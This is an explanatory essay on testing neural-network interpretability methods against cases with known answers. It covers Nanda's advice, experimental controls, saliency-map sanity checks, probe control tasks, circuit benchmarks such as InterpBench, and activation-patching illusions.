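# Testing interpretability methods where the answer is already known

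## What is the advice, and why would a researcher need it?

Interpretability is the study of what artificial neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Engineers design a network's training procedure, but training sets the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Researchers have built many methods to find out. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has urged them to try those methods first on systems whose workings they already know. The known workings serve as *ground truth*, which means facts about the system established independently of the method being tested.

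Researchers need this advice because an interpretability method always returns a result, such as an accuracy, a ranking of components or a coloured picture, and a faulty method's results take the same form as a sound one's. A researcher who reports that a certain layer of an ordinary language model retrieves facts about Paris has no known answer to check that claim against.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes some of the habits that researchers have developed without a known answer to check against. They report the examples on which a method did well and leave out the failures. They often don't compare the method with a simple alternative. They also spend more effort showing that an explanation is understandable than that it matches the model's real mechanism, so a persuasive explanation can do better than a faithful one.

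### The methods in plain words

A network processes an input by computing layer after layer of numbers, called its activations. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in those activations. For example, the activations may shift in one direction when a text is in French. Features are hard to identify from single neurons because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. A *circuit* is the subset of the network's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a task.

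A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many labelled texts, saves the activations at one layer, and fits the classifier (often plain logistic regression) to predict the labels. High accuracy on new texts means that layer contains the information in a form the probe can extract.

*Activation patching* is an intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one chosen activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark. Written out, the effect of patching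 a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}]}))$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde{h}$ the activations copied in from the other run, and $M$ a score for the output, commonly the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong answer.

Patching needs a separate run for every component, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. *Attribution* scores how much each input or component contributed to an output, and gradient-based attribution avoids the separate runs. It multiplies the rate at which the output would change under a tiny change to a component by the difference between that component's values in the two runs. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every connection in the network. The estimate can be badly wrong where the output does not change in proportion to the component. Researchers also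 compute gradients for the pixels of an image to make a *saliency map*, a picture of the regions said to matter, but some kinds of saliency map turned out to be insensitive to what the network had learned.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The standard training objective is to minimise

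$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $z$ the list of how strongly each dictionary entry is active. The first term penalises a bad copy and the second penalises using many entries at once. Nothing in the formula concerns meaning, or whether the original network makes any use of an entry. People supply the meaning afterwards, by looking at the inputs that activate an entry most and giving it a name. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the resulting features may be illusory or play no causal part, and that in a badly tuned SAE between 10% and 50% of the dictionary may almost never activate at all.

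### Positive and negative controls

Laboratory scientists have the same trouble with their instruments and deal with it by running controls. In a *positive control*, the target is known to be present and the method should find it, while in a *negative control*, the target is known to be absent and the method should find nothing. *RIPOSTE*, a 2015 framework for laboratory research, recommends both as routine checks that an assay works. *The controls that got out of control*, a 2025 article on controls, calls them generally boring because they only reflect what a field has already established.

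*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer. Some samples get an antibiotic that blocks biofilm completely (the positive control), and others get no compound (the negative control). Each control can reveal a fault that the other can't. If no biofilm grew in the untreated samples, every candidate compound would look like a success. If biofilm grew despite the antibiotic, a compound might appear useless only because the assay was broken. The article also describes a study of brain stimulation and motor learning in which the negative control failed. Some participants who had received no intervention still changed significantly in how accurately they responded, so it was risky to attribute the changes in the treated groups to the treatment.

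Both kinds of control also apply to interpretability. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) used them on methods that score how much a human concept influences an image classifier for skin cancer. One such method, TCAV, represents the concept as a direction in the activations. It recovered 11 of 16 control targets, but on a classifier trained with shuffled labels, its largest effect was still 83% as big as the typical largest effect on the real melanoma classifiers. The positive controls alone would have made TCAV look much better. One shuffled classifier is weak evidence, though, and in this study it did not separate TCAV from the other methods.

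### Nanda's argument

Nanda made his case around New Year 2023 in a series of posts listing 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that tries to work out the internal mechanism behind a behaviour. The case is in the seventh post, on techniques, tooling and automation. The newsletter ML & AI Safety Updates (2023) announced the list in the first week of January.

The advice is to validate a method on cases where the answer is known before relying on it where the answer is unknown. Nanda is sceptical by default of any claim about a network's internals, and more so of claims that a technique works in general or can run without human judgement. The space of possible circuits is enormous, and at the time each paper seemed to use its own ad hoc tools and standard of evidence. The field lacked what he called "grounding", meaning concrete systems and circuits that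 people understood well enough to see how a technique performs on them and what it misses. He proposed treating such circuits as training data. Researchers would develop techniques that work on the known circuits, refine them, and use them to look for new ones. They would then work out the new circuits as fully as they could to learn how far the techniques generalise.

Researchers had little ground truth to test methods against. Nanda counted about three well-understood circuits in real language models, and thought the field might do better to wait for at least 20 varied ones before focusing on automation. He observed that people new to the field tend to dismiss slow manual analysis and jump to whatever scales, which makes it easy for them to fool themselves.

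Known circuits are also an imperfect answer key, because researchers found them with interpretability tools. The best-known one lets the language model GPT-2 Small complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Researchers relied on a form of patching to find it, so testing patching against that circuit is partly a test of whether patching agrees with itself. Nanda seems aware of this problem, since his list includes trying to disprove that widely cited circuits are well understood.

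Another of his suggestions, which avoids the circularity, is to look for cases where a technique fails, then work out why it fails and whether anyone could have noticed. These cases can come from a real model or from a *toy model*, a network or synthetic dataset that the researcher builds to contain the misleading case and that is simple enough for people to understand fully. (He has since grown warier of toy models and turned towards language models that researchers train to have a known property.) He thought patching was likely to fail when a component depends on two conditions at once and the researcher patches only one.

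### A toy model that misleads

That case can be worked through by hand with a model that has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. Both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The model also stores a third value, C, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, but nothing downstream uses it. The output is either A AND B, which is 1 only if both are 1, or A OR B, which is 1 if at least one is. Either way, the output is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

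| Test | Output is A AND B | Output is A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy clean A into the corrupted run, giving (1, 0) | Stays 0, no effect | Rises to 1 |
| Copy corrupted A into the clean run, giving (0, 1) | Falls to 0 | Stays 1, no effect |
| Copy C in either direction | No effect | No effect |
| Train a probe for A, B or C | Perfect accuracy | Perfect accuracy |

B behaves exactly as A does. In the AND model, a researcher who only copied clean values into the corrupted run, one at a time, would conclude that neither input matters, when the model needs both. Corrupting one value in the clean run reveals the dependence. In the OR model, copying one clean value into the corrupted run reveals the dependence, while corrupting one value in the clean run does not.

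Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two gates. They call copying clean values into a corrupted run *denoising*, and copying corrupted values into a clean run *noising*. A denoising effect shows that the patched activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour, and a noising effect shows that it was necessary to maintain it. Neither implies the other, and a null result in one direction establishes very little.

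Patching A and B together would reveal the dependence under either gate. This is easy with two inputs, but a network with 100 components has 4,950 pairs, and the behaviour may depend on more than two components.

Gradient-based attribution has the same blind spots as the patching it approximates. AND can be written as $AB$ and OR as $A + B - AB$, so the gradient with respect to A is $B$ for AND and $1 - B$ for OR. At the corrupted run, where B is 0, the gradient for AND is zero, and a method that relies on it gives A no credit. At the clean run, where B is 1, the gradient for OR is zero. Which blind spot appears depends on where the researcher evaluates the gradient.

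The OR case occurs in real models. In GPT-2 Small, some attention heads (components that move information between words) copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When researchers disable one of them, a backup head that normally does little takes over. Such backups replace about 70% of the lost contribution, according to a figure that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. The disabled head therefore looks less important than it is, though researchers can usually still notice the remaining 30% loss.

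Patching also can only find what differs between the two chosen inputs. If the model has another input, D, that is 1 in both runs, patching D replaces a 1 with a 1 and changes nothing, even if the output is A AND D. Similarly, comparing prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden can locate components that distinguish the two leaders, but will miss any that encode only that the answer should be a country.

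The probe's perfect score on C correctly shows that the model stores C, but it would be a mistake to infer that the model uses it. An SAE would be no more reliable here. At best, it would return one dictionary entry for each stored value, and the entry for C would look as good as the entry for A.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a more misleading version in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Their tiny network takes three integers and outputs their sum. One internal unit holds the sum of the first two, another holds the third, and a middle unit holds the total of all three. The output depends only on the middle unit. Someone who guessed that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third would find both quantities in the network with perfect accuracy, but would be wrong about the mechanism.

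*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used a synthetic task to show that trained networks encode properties they do not need, although smaller models seemed less prone to this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about which components matter.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports something similar in language models. It splits activations into SAE features and compares the features a probe relied on with those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing the features in both groups flipped the answer substantially more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. The comparison relies on an SAE and gradients, so it uses one partly tested method to evaluate another. But removing features is a direct intervention, and it doesn't depend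 on subjective labels.

### Scepticism and baselines

Nanda (2025) returned to the subject in a series of posts on how to do research. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he says that wrong hypotheses are a normal part of the work, as are elegant methods that lose to crude baselines, and he asks researchers to look constantly for alternative explanations, strong baselines and bugs. In the second post, he estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers were not sceptical enough. One of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he can see a simple, boring explanation for the results that nobody tested. His estimate is one experienced reader's impression rather than a count, but the late-2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still lists missing baselines among the field's problems.

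According to the same post, telling people to try harder to be sceptical does not work well, because too little scepticism feels just like doing research. A test with a known answer can expose a mistake even when the researcher has no doubts. It does not replace the baseline, because a probe might recover a known feature perfectly and still do no better than a keyword search of the input text. The researcher would find that out only by running the keyword search.

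## What earlier checks showed that a convincing explanation can be wrong?

### A dead salmon and a known chip

Neuroscientists were testing their methods on cases with known answers well before Nanda recommended it. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested each voxel, one of the small volumes into which the scanner divides the brain, for a change in signal while a photograph was shown. At a commonly used threshold (p < 0.001), 16 of 8,064 voxels counted as active, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

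With that many tests, chance alone would produce about eight false hits if the voxels were independent. When the researchers applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. Every major software package already offered such corrections. But in the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that only 74% of 260 relevant articles from 2008 in *NeuroImage* had used one.

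The salmon was a negative control, so it couldn't show whether the same analysis would find something real. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, an early processor that ran the Apple I and had plenty of real structure to find. Engineers had mapped its 3,510 transistors well enough to simulate it exactly. Jonas and Kording ran three video games on the simulation and analysed the recordings as if they came from a brain.

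| Method | Result | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | Several "types" of transistor | There is one physical type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,565 have no effect, 1,560 stop every game, the rest stop only some games | Transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
| Plot each transistor's activity against the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A few respond strongly to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct connection to brightness |
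| Average the activity within each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Check whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | The registers influence the accumulator, and two parts of the decoder communicate | The first is right and the second is wrong |
| Reduce all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

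Most of these measurements are accurate. Some transistors really are necessary for Donkey Kong and not for Space Invaders, but it would be a mistake to call one of them a Donkey Kong transistor. Interpretability researchers risk the same mistake when they disable part of a network, see one behaviour disappear, and name the part after that behaviour.

The study has limits as a test. Jonas and Kording relied on their own judgement, rather than a score for understanding, to conclude that the results fell well short of what an engineering student learns. They also recorded only the start-up of three games. They thought that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

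### Sanity checks for saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known negative controls in interpretability. Researchers had invented many kinds of saliency map, often guided by which pictures looked best. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the network's class score with respect to each pixel. Gradient-times-input multiplies that gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then does a similar multiplication. GradCAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as it passes back through the network, which makes the picture cleaner. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together.

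The first test randomises the model's weights. The researcher computes a map for a trained network, then replaces the weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down until nothing learned is left. At each stage, the researcher computes the map again and measures how similar it is to the original. (Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while leaving the others alone.)

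The second test randomises the data by shuffling the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7. The researcher trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, this network does no better than guessing. The researcher then compares its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels.

A trained network and a fully randomised one share only their architecture and the input image. If a method always gives both networks the same map, the map must come from those two things and can't explain anything the trained network learned. Such a method would be useless for finding out why a trained network makes mistakes.

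Adebayo and colleagues showed how a plausible picture can arise this way. Take a network that slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel $p$ is

$$g_p = \sum_{q \in N(p)} a_q\, w_{q-p}$$

where $N(p)$ is the 3×3 block of pixels centred on $p$, $w_{q-p}$ is the filter weight for that offset, and $a_q$ is 1 if the filter's result at $q$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In a uniform region, every pixel has the same pattern of ones and zeros around it, so every pixel gets the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge. The map therefore shows the outlines of objects even if the filter is random, and a viewer may take those outlines for the network's reasons.

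The researchers mainly used Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and randomised it in 17 stages. They also used two small networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing, and ran the shuffled-label test on those. They measured how similar the maps were in four ways: the rank correlation of pixel scores with their signs, the same correlation without signs, SSIM, which compares local structure, and the correlation between summaries of the maps' outlines. To calibrate these measures, they compared real maps with random noise and got values close to zero.

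Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially, and the researchers judged that they passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed on any network, however much of it the researchers randomised. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map changed but still highlighted most of the digit. The result for integrated gradients and gradient-times-input depended on the measure. A bird was still recognisable in their maps after several stages of randomisation, and the correlation ignoring signs stayed high, but the correlation including signs fell to zero almost immediately.

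In one example, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and for one with completely random weights. A viewer could not have told from the maps which network had learned anything about bones.

Passing both tests is only weak evidence that a method works. A method that generated new random noise every time would also pass, because its maps would always change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy, still describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

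### What the replies changed

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had confounded the test. In a picture of a handwritten digit, a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may do so too, because the picture contains nothing else to respond to. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the weights.

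They built tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's map. In one, each digit image might also contain a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both to 99% accuracy. In another task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well. Both highlighted the relevant object in the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones.

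This is good evidence that guided backpropagation depends on the weights at least sometimes. But it consists of example maps for only two methods, judged by eye, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against relying on visual judgment. It also doesn't help the radiologist, whose X-rays are natural images of the kind on which the method failed. Yona and Greenfeld accepted that nobody should use a method that is independent of the model, but they worried that the checks, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish one method from another.

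Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between randomisation tests and a blurring test. In the blurring test, they blurred the regions that scored highest in each map and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients on this test, though the gradient and integrated gradients had done better than guided backpropagation under randomisation. LRP passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each input's contribution. Binder and several co-authors had helped to invent it, so they had a stake in the answer, but their criticisms can be checked independently.

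One criticism concerns noise. SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between patches of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a map is mostly noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. Gradients in deep networks do resemble noise, so a gradient map can get an excellent score partly for being uninformative.

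The other criticism is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should look similar afterwards. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no random layer above them can respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if one group of channels is ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights have at most about a 3% chance of letting the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. In one such network, the class scores after randomising a layer were still significantly correlated with the original scores.

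Binder and colleagues did not reject the claim that changing a model's parameters should change its explanation. They recommended using the test to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but not to rank the methods that pass.

The X-ray example is enough to show that a map can look convincing and reveal nothing about training. That claim still holds, but the ranking of methods by how much their maps change does not. The general claim that guided backpropagation's maps don't depend on what the network learned is also too strong, because on some tasks they do.

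Researchers now tend to use the test more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic because of the problems Binder and colleagues described. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, shows that the result still depends heavily on the similarity measure. After full randomisation, the highest-scoring tenth of the patches in the model's built-in explanation map had an overlap of 0.109 with those in the original, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine similarity between the two maps was 0.963, which would look like a clear failure on its own, but it was high because the maps were smooth and never negative.

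*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the whole backward calculations that produce the maps, rather than the finished maps. This can separate a trained network from a randomised one even when their maps look alike. The comparison doesn't help someone who sees only the map, but it matters more for researchers who use attribution to locate circuits, because they could pick the wrong components if the method is insensitive.

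### Control tasks for probes

Probes can also succeed on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) passed 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. A simple probe still classified the reviews as positive or negative more accurately than chance. The paper recommends running every analysis on a randomised network as well, and calls this a low bar.

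A high score may also come from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so the probe has to memorise the list. They defined

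$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

and tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe scored a tenth of a point higher on the real task, but it could learn an arbitrary list almost as well as grammar. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore poor evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the hidden layer removed much of that ability and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

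Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). On an untrained network, a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6. On accuracy alone, the second layer is barely better than a network that has learned nothing from context. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network rely more on recognising individual words.

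Control tasks assume that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this assumption after its own probing method reached 74.48% on a control task. That score would have made the method the least selective in the study, contradicting the other results. The labels are random, but each depends on which word is present, and a language model's activations carry that information. A low selectivity score can therefore come from easy access to word identity as well as from a powerful probe.

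More recent work adapts the control to whatever shortcut seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a state from the model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Beating this control is much better evidence than raw accuracy, but it rules out only the shortcut that the researchers thought of.

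### Planting the decisive feature

The randomisation checks and control tasks are negative controls. A positive control for an attribution method requires knowing what the network uses. Adding a conspicuous feature to the data isn't enough, because the network may ignore it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection to an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), in which a network could classify backgrounds perfectly without using the planted foreground object.

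Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels by coin flip, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label. Then they altered every image with a positive label by adding a watermark or pixel noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. A network that scores above 95% on new images must be using the alteration. It may be using either the presence or the absence of the alteration, so the region an explanation should highlight is the same for both classes.

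They measured the share of total attribution that fell inside that region,

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $F$ is the set of pixels in the region. The right answer is close to 100%. They trained 100 networks, kept the 70% that passed 95% accuracy, and tested five methods. The best was SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution by averaging over combinations of features. It put 69% of its attribution on regions that covered 40% of the image on average, where a random map would have put 40%. Methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the evidence. For most combinations of method and alteration, attribution to the region did not clearly rise during training, even as the network came to rely on it more.

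The plain gradient and GradCAM were among the five methods. Both had passed Adebayo and colleagues' checks, but neither consistently found the planted feature, which is direct evidence that passing those checks is not enough to show a method is reliable. Yona and Greenfeld had found the gradient accurate on their own planted tasks, probably because they used large, distinct objects and judged the maps by eye.

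Zhou and colleagues applied the same procedure to text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then replaced every article with "the" in reviews labeled positive and with "a" in those labeled negative. The network classified over 97% of reviews correctly, which it could only do by using the articles. Many researchers had read attention weights as a measure of each word's importance, but the articles received only 8.6% of the network's total attention weight, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

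Zhou and colleagues also explain why they didn't just remove features and watch the prediction, the kind of test Binder and colleagues had used. Such a test can miss a feature that matters if another feature is enough to keep the prediction the same, just as noising one input of an OR gate changes nothing while the other input is on. This makes the conflict Binder and colleagues found harder to interpret.

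They recommended that researchers "dry run" a planned interpretability method on models guaranteed to use known features before analysing the real model. Nanda gave similar advice less than two years later, but their approach covers only part of what he wanted to test. A planted watermark shows which pixels the network relies on, but not which internal components detect the watermark or how they combine, so it can't be used to score a claim about a circuit.

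## How are tests with known answers built, and what have they found?

To score a claim about a circuit, researchers need a network whose circuit they know. They can write the network's weights themselves, or choose a circuit and train a network to follow it.

### Compiled and trained circuits

Tracr is a compiler for transformers, the kind of network behind language models. It takes a short program in a language called RASP and produces the weights of a transformer that runs it. One such program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled transformer, one layer marks each token as x or not x, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. Researchers can run a circuit-finding method on this network and compare the result with the program.

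Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, object that compiled networks look very little like trained ones. Most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and no two features share the same space. The researchers therefore trained 86 small transformers, each to follow a known circuit. In 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and in the other it is a simplified version of the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary.

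Their training method is strict interchange intervention training, or SIIT. It works as follows:

1. Assign each part of the chosen circuit to a component of the new transformer, either an attention head or an MLP layer (a layer that processes each token separately). Leave some components unassigned.
2. Draw two inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. Run the circuit on $b$ with one variable $V$ set to the value it would have on $s$. Patch the matching component $\Pi(V)$ of the transformer in the same way, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
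3. Patch an unassigned component $U$ from $s$ into the run on $b$, and penalise the transformer if its output departs from the correct answer for $b$.
4. Penalise ordinary mistakes on unpatched inputs.

With $H$ for the circuit and $T$ for the transformer, the penalties in steps 2 and 3 are

$$\text{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\ T_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ T_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

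where $y_b$ is the correct answer for $b$. An older method, interchange intervention training, leaves out step 3, and this allows a network to hide computation outside the circuit. Suppose the task is to output $3x+2$, and the assigned unit computes exactly that. Two unassigned units could add $x$ and subtract $x$. The network would pass every check in steps 2 and 4, but patching either extra unit would change its output. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without step 3, components outside the circuit did affect the output. With step 3, they trained until every patch on the validation data gave the intended result.

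Even this answer key is incomplete. When the researchers replaced components with their average activation, only those in the circuit mattered, but some components outside the circuit also mattered when replaced with zero. Step 3 only stops an unassigned component from varying with the input in a way that changes the answer, so the component can still contribute a constant that the network needs.

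### Which circuit-finding methods did best

A circuit-finding method gives each connection a score, and a researcher keeps the connections above some threshold. To avoid depending on one threshold, Gupta and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{true}} > s_{\text{false}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{true}} = s_{\text{false}})$$

where $s_{\text{true}}$ is the score of a randomly chosen connection in the circuit and $s_{\text{false}}$ the score of a randomly chosen connection outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They compared five methods on 16 of the networks.

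| Method | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Patches connections one at a time and drops those with little effect | Best overall |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Averages gradients at several points between two runs | Statistically indistinguishable from ACDC |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Trains a mask that switches connections off | Close third, significantly behind ACDC |
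| Subnetwork probing on components | Trains a mask over whole components | Clearly behind ACDC (p ≈ 0.0004) |
| Plain attribution patching | Uses the gradient from a single run | Poor |

Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not shown whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better. In this comparison, a randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen score for the component version of subnetwork probing about 74% of the time. On one task, though, every method except plain attribution patching beat ACDC.

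A gradient taken at a single run can miss the effect of input A through an AND or OR gate. Averaging the gradient along the straight path between the two runs fixes this, because the average gradient with respect to A is one half for both gates.

But the poor result for plain attribution patching may partly come from how the researchers trained the networks. They found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect accuracy on the patching checks. A gradient method could do better on a network with less extreme training.

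Compiled networks, by contrast, can make a method look better than it is. As an invented example, suppose the three true connections in a compiled network have effects of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05, and the four false ones have effects of exactly zero. Any method that detects non-zero effects gets an AUROC of 1. If a trained version has the same true effects but its false connections have effects of 0.1, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the weakest true connection ranks below a false one, and the AUROC falls to 11/12, or about 0.92. Gupta and colleagues found signs that circuits were harder to recover from their trained networks than from Tracr's compiled ones.

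The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) extended the comparison to four tasks and five models, most of them ordinary language models. Attribution methods and methods that train a mask did best at locating circuits. Because nobody knows the full circuits of ordinary models, the benchmark mostly scored how well a proposed circuit preserves the model's behaviour. It also tested methods for finding a particular variable in a set of activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns from labelled examples, did best, and SAE features were no better than individual neurons.

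### When patching creates the effect it seems to find

DAS searches for a direction in the activations along which patching changes the output in a chosen way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can have this effect even when the network doesn't normally use that direction.

Their toy network takes a number $x$, stores the three values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is therefore always $x$. The first value is disconnected, because nothing reads it. The second is dormant, which means that it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third value carries $x$ to the output. Patching along a direction $v$ of length one gives

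$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

where $h$ holds the original activations and $h'$ those from the other run. Take $x = 1$, patch from a run with $x = 5$, and let $v$ point equally along the first two values. The patch adds 2 to each of them, giving $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of 5. This is exactly what patching the third value would do, yet patching either of the first two alone would leave the output at 1. The disconnected value differs between the runs, and the patch copies part of that difference into the dormant one.

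Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. In the task with John and Mary, the model uses a signal about which name came first. Some heads write this signal and later heads read it. Earlier work had found that the MLP layer between them contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on that layer and on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

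| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

(No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there they removed the part that the three main name-copying heads cannot read.)

The direction in the MLP layer loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. As with saliency maps, a result that persists with random weights can't be evidence of what the layer learned. The researchers recommend running DAS on bottlenecks such as the residual stream, and checking how the network writes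 and reads the direction as well as what patching it does.

The finding also affects research on editing facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, that could be patched to make it say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They showed that such a patch is nearly equivalent to a common way of editing weights. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer.

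### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think such directions simply reflect how networks spread information across many units, and that a good method should find them.

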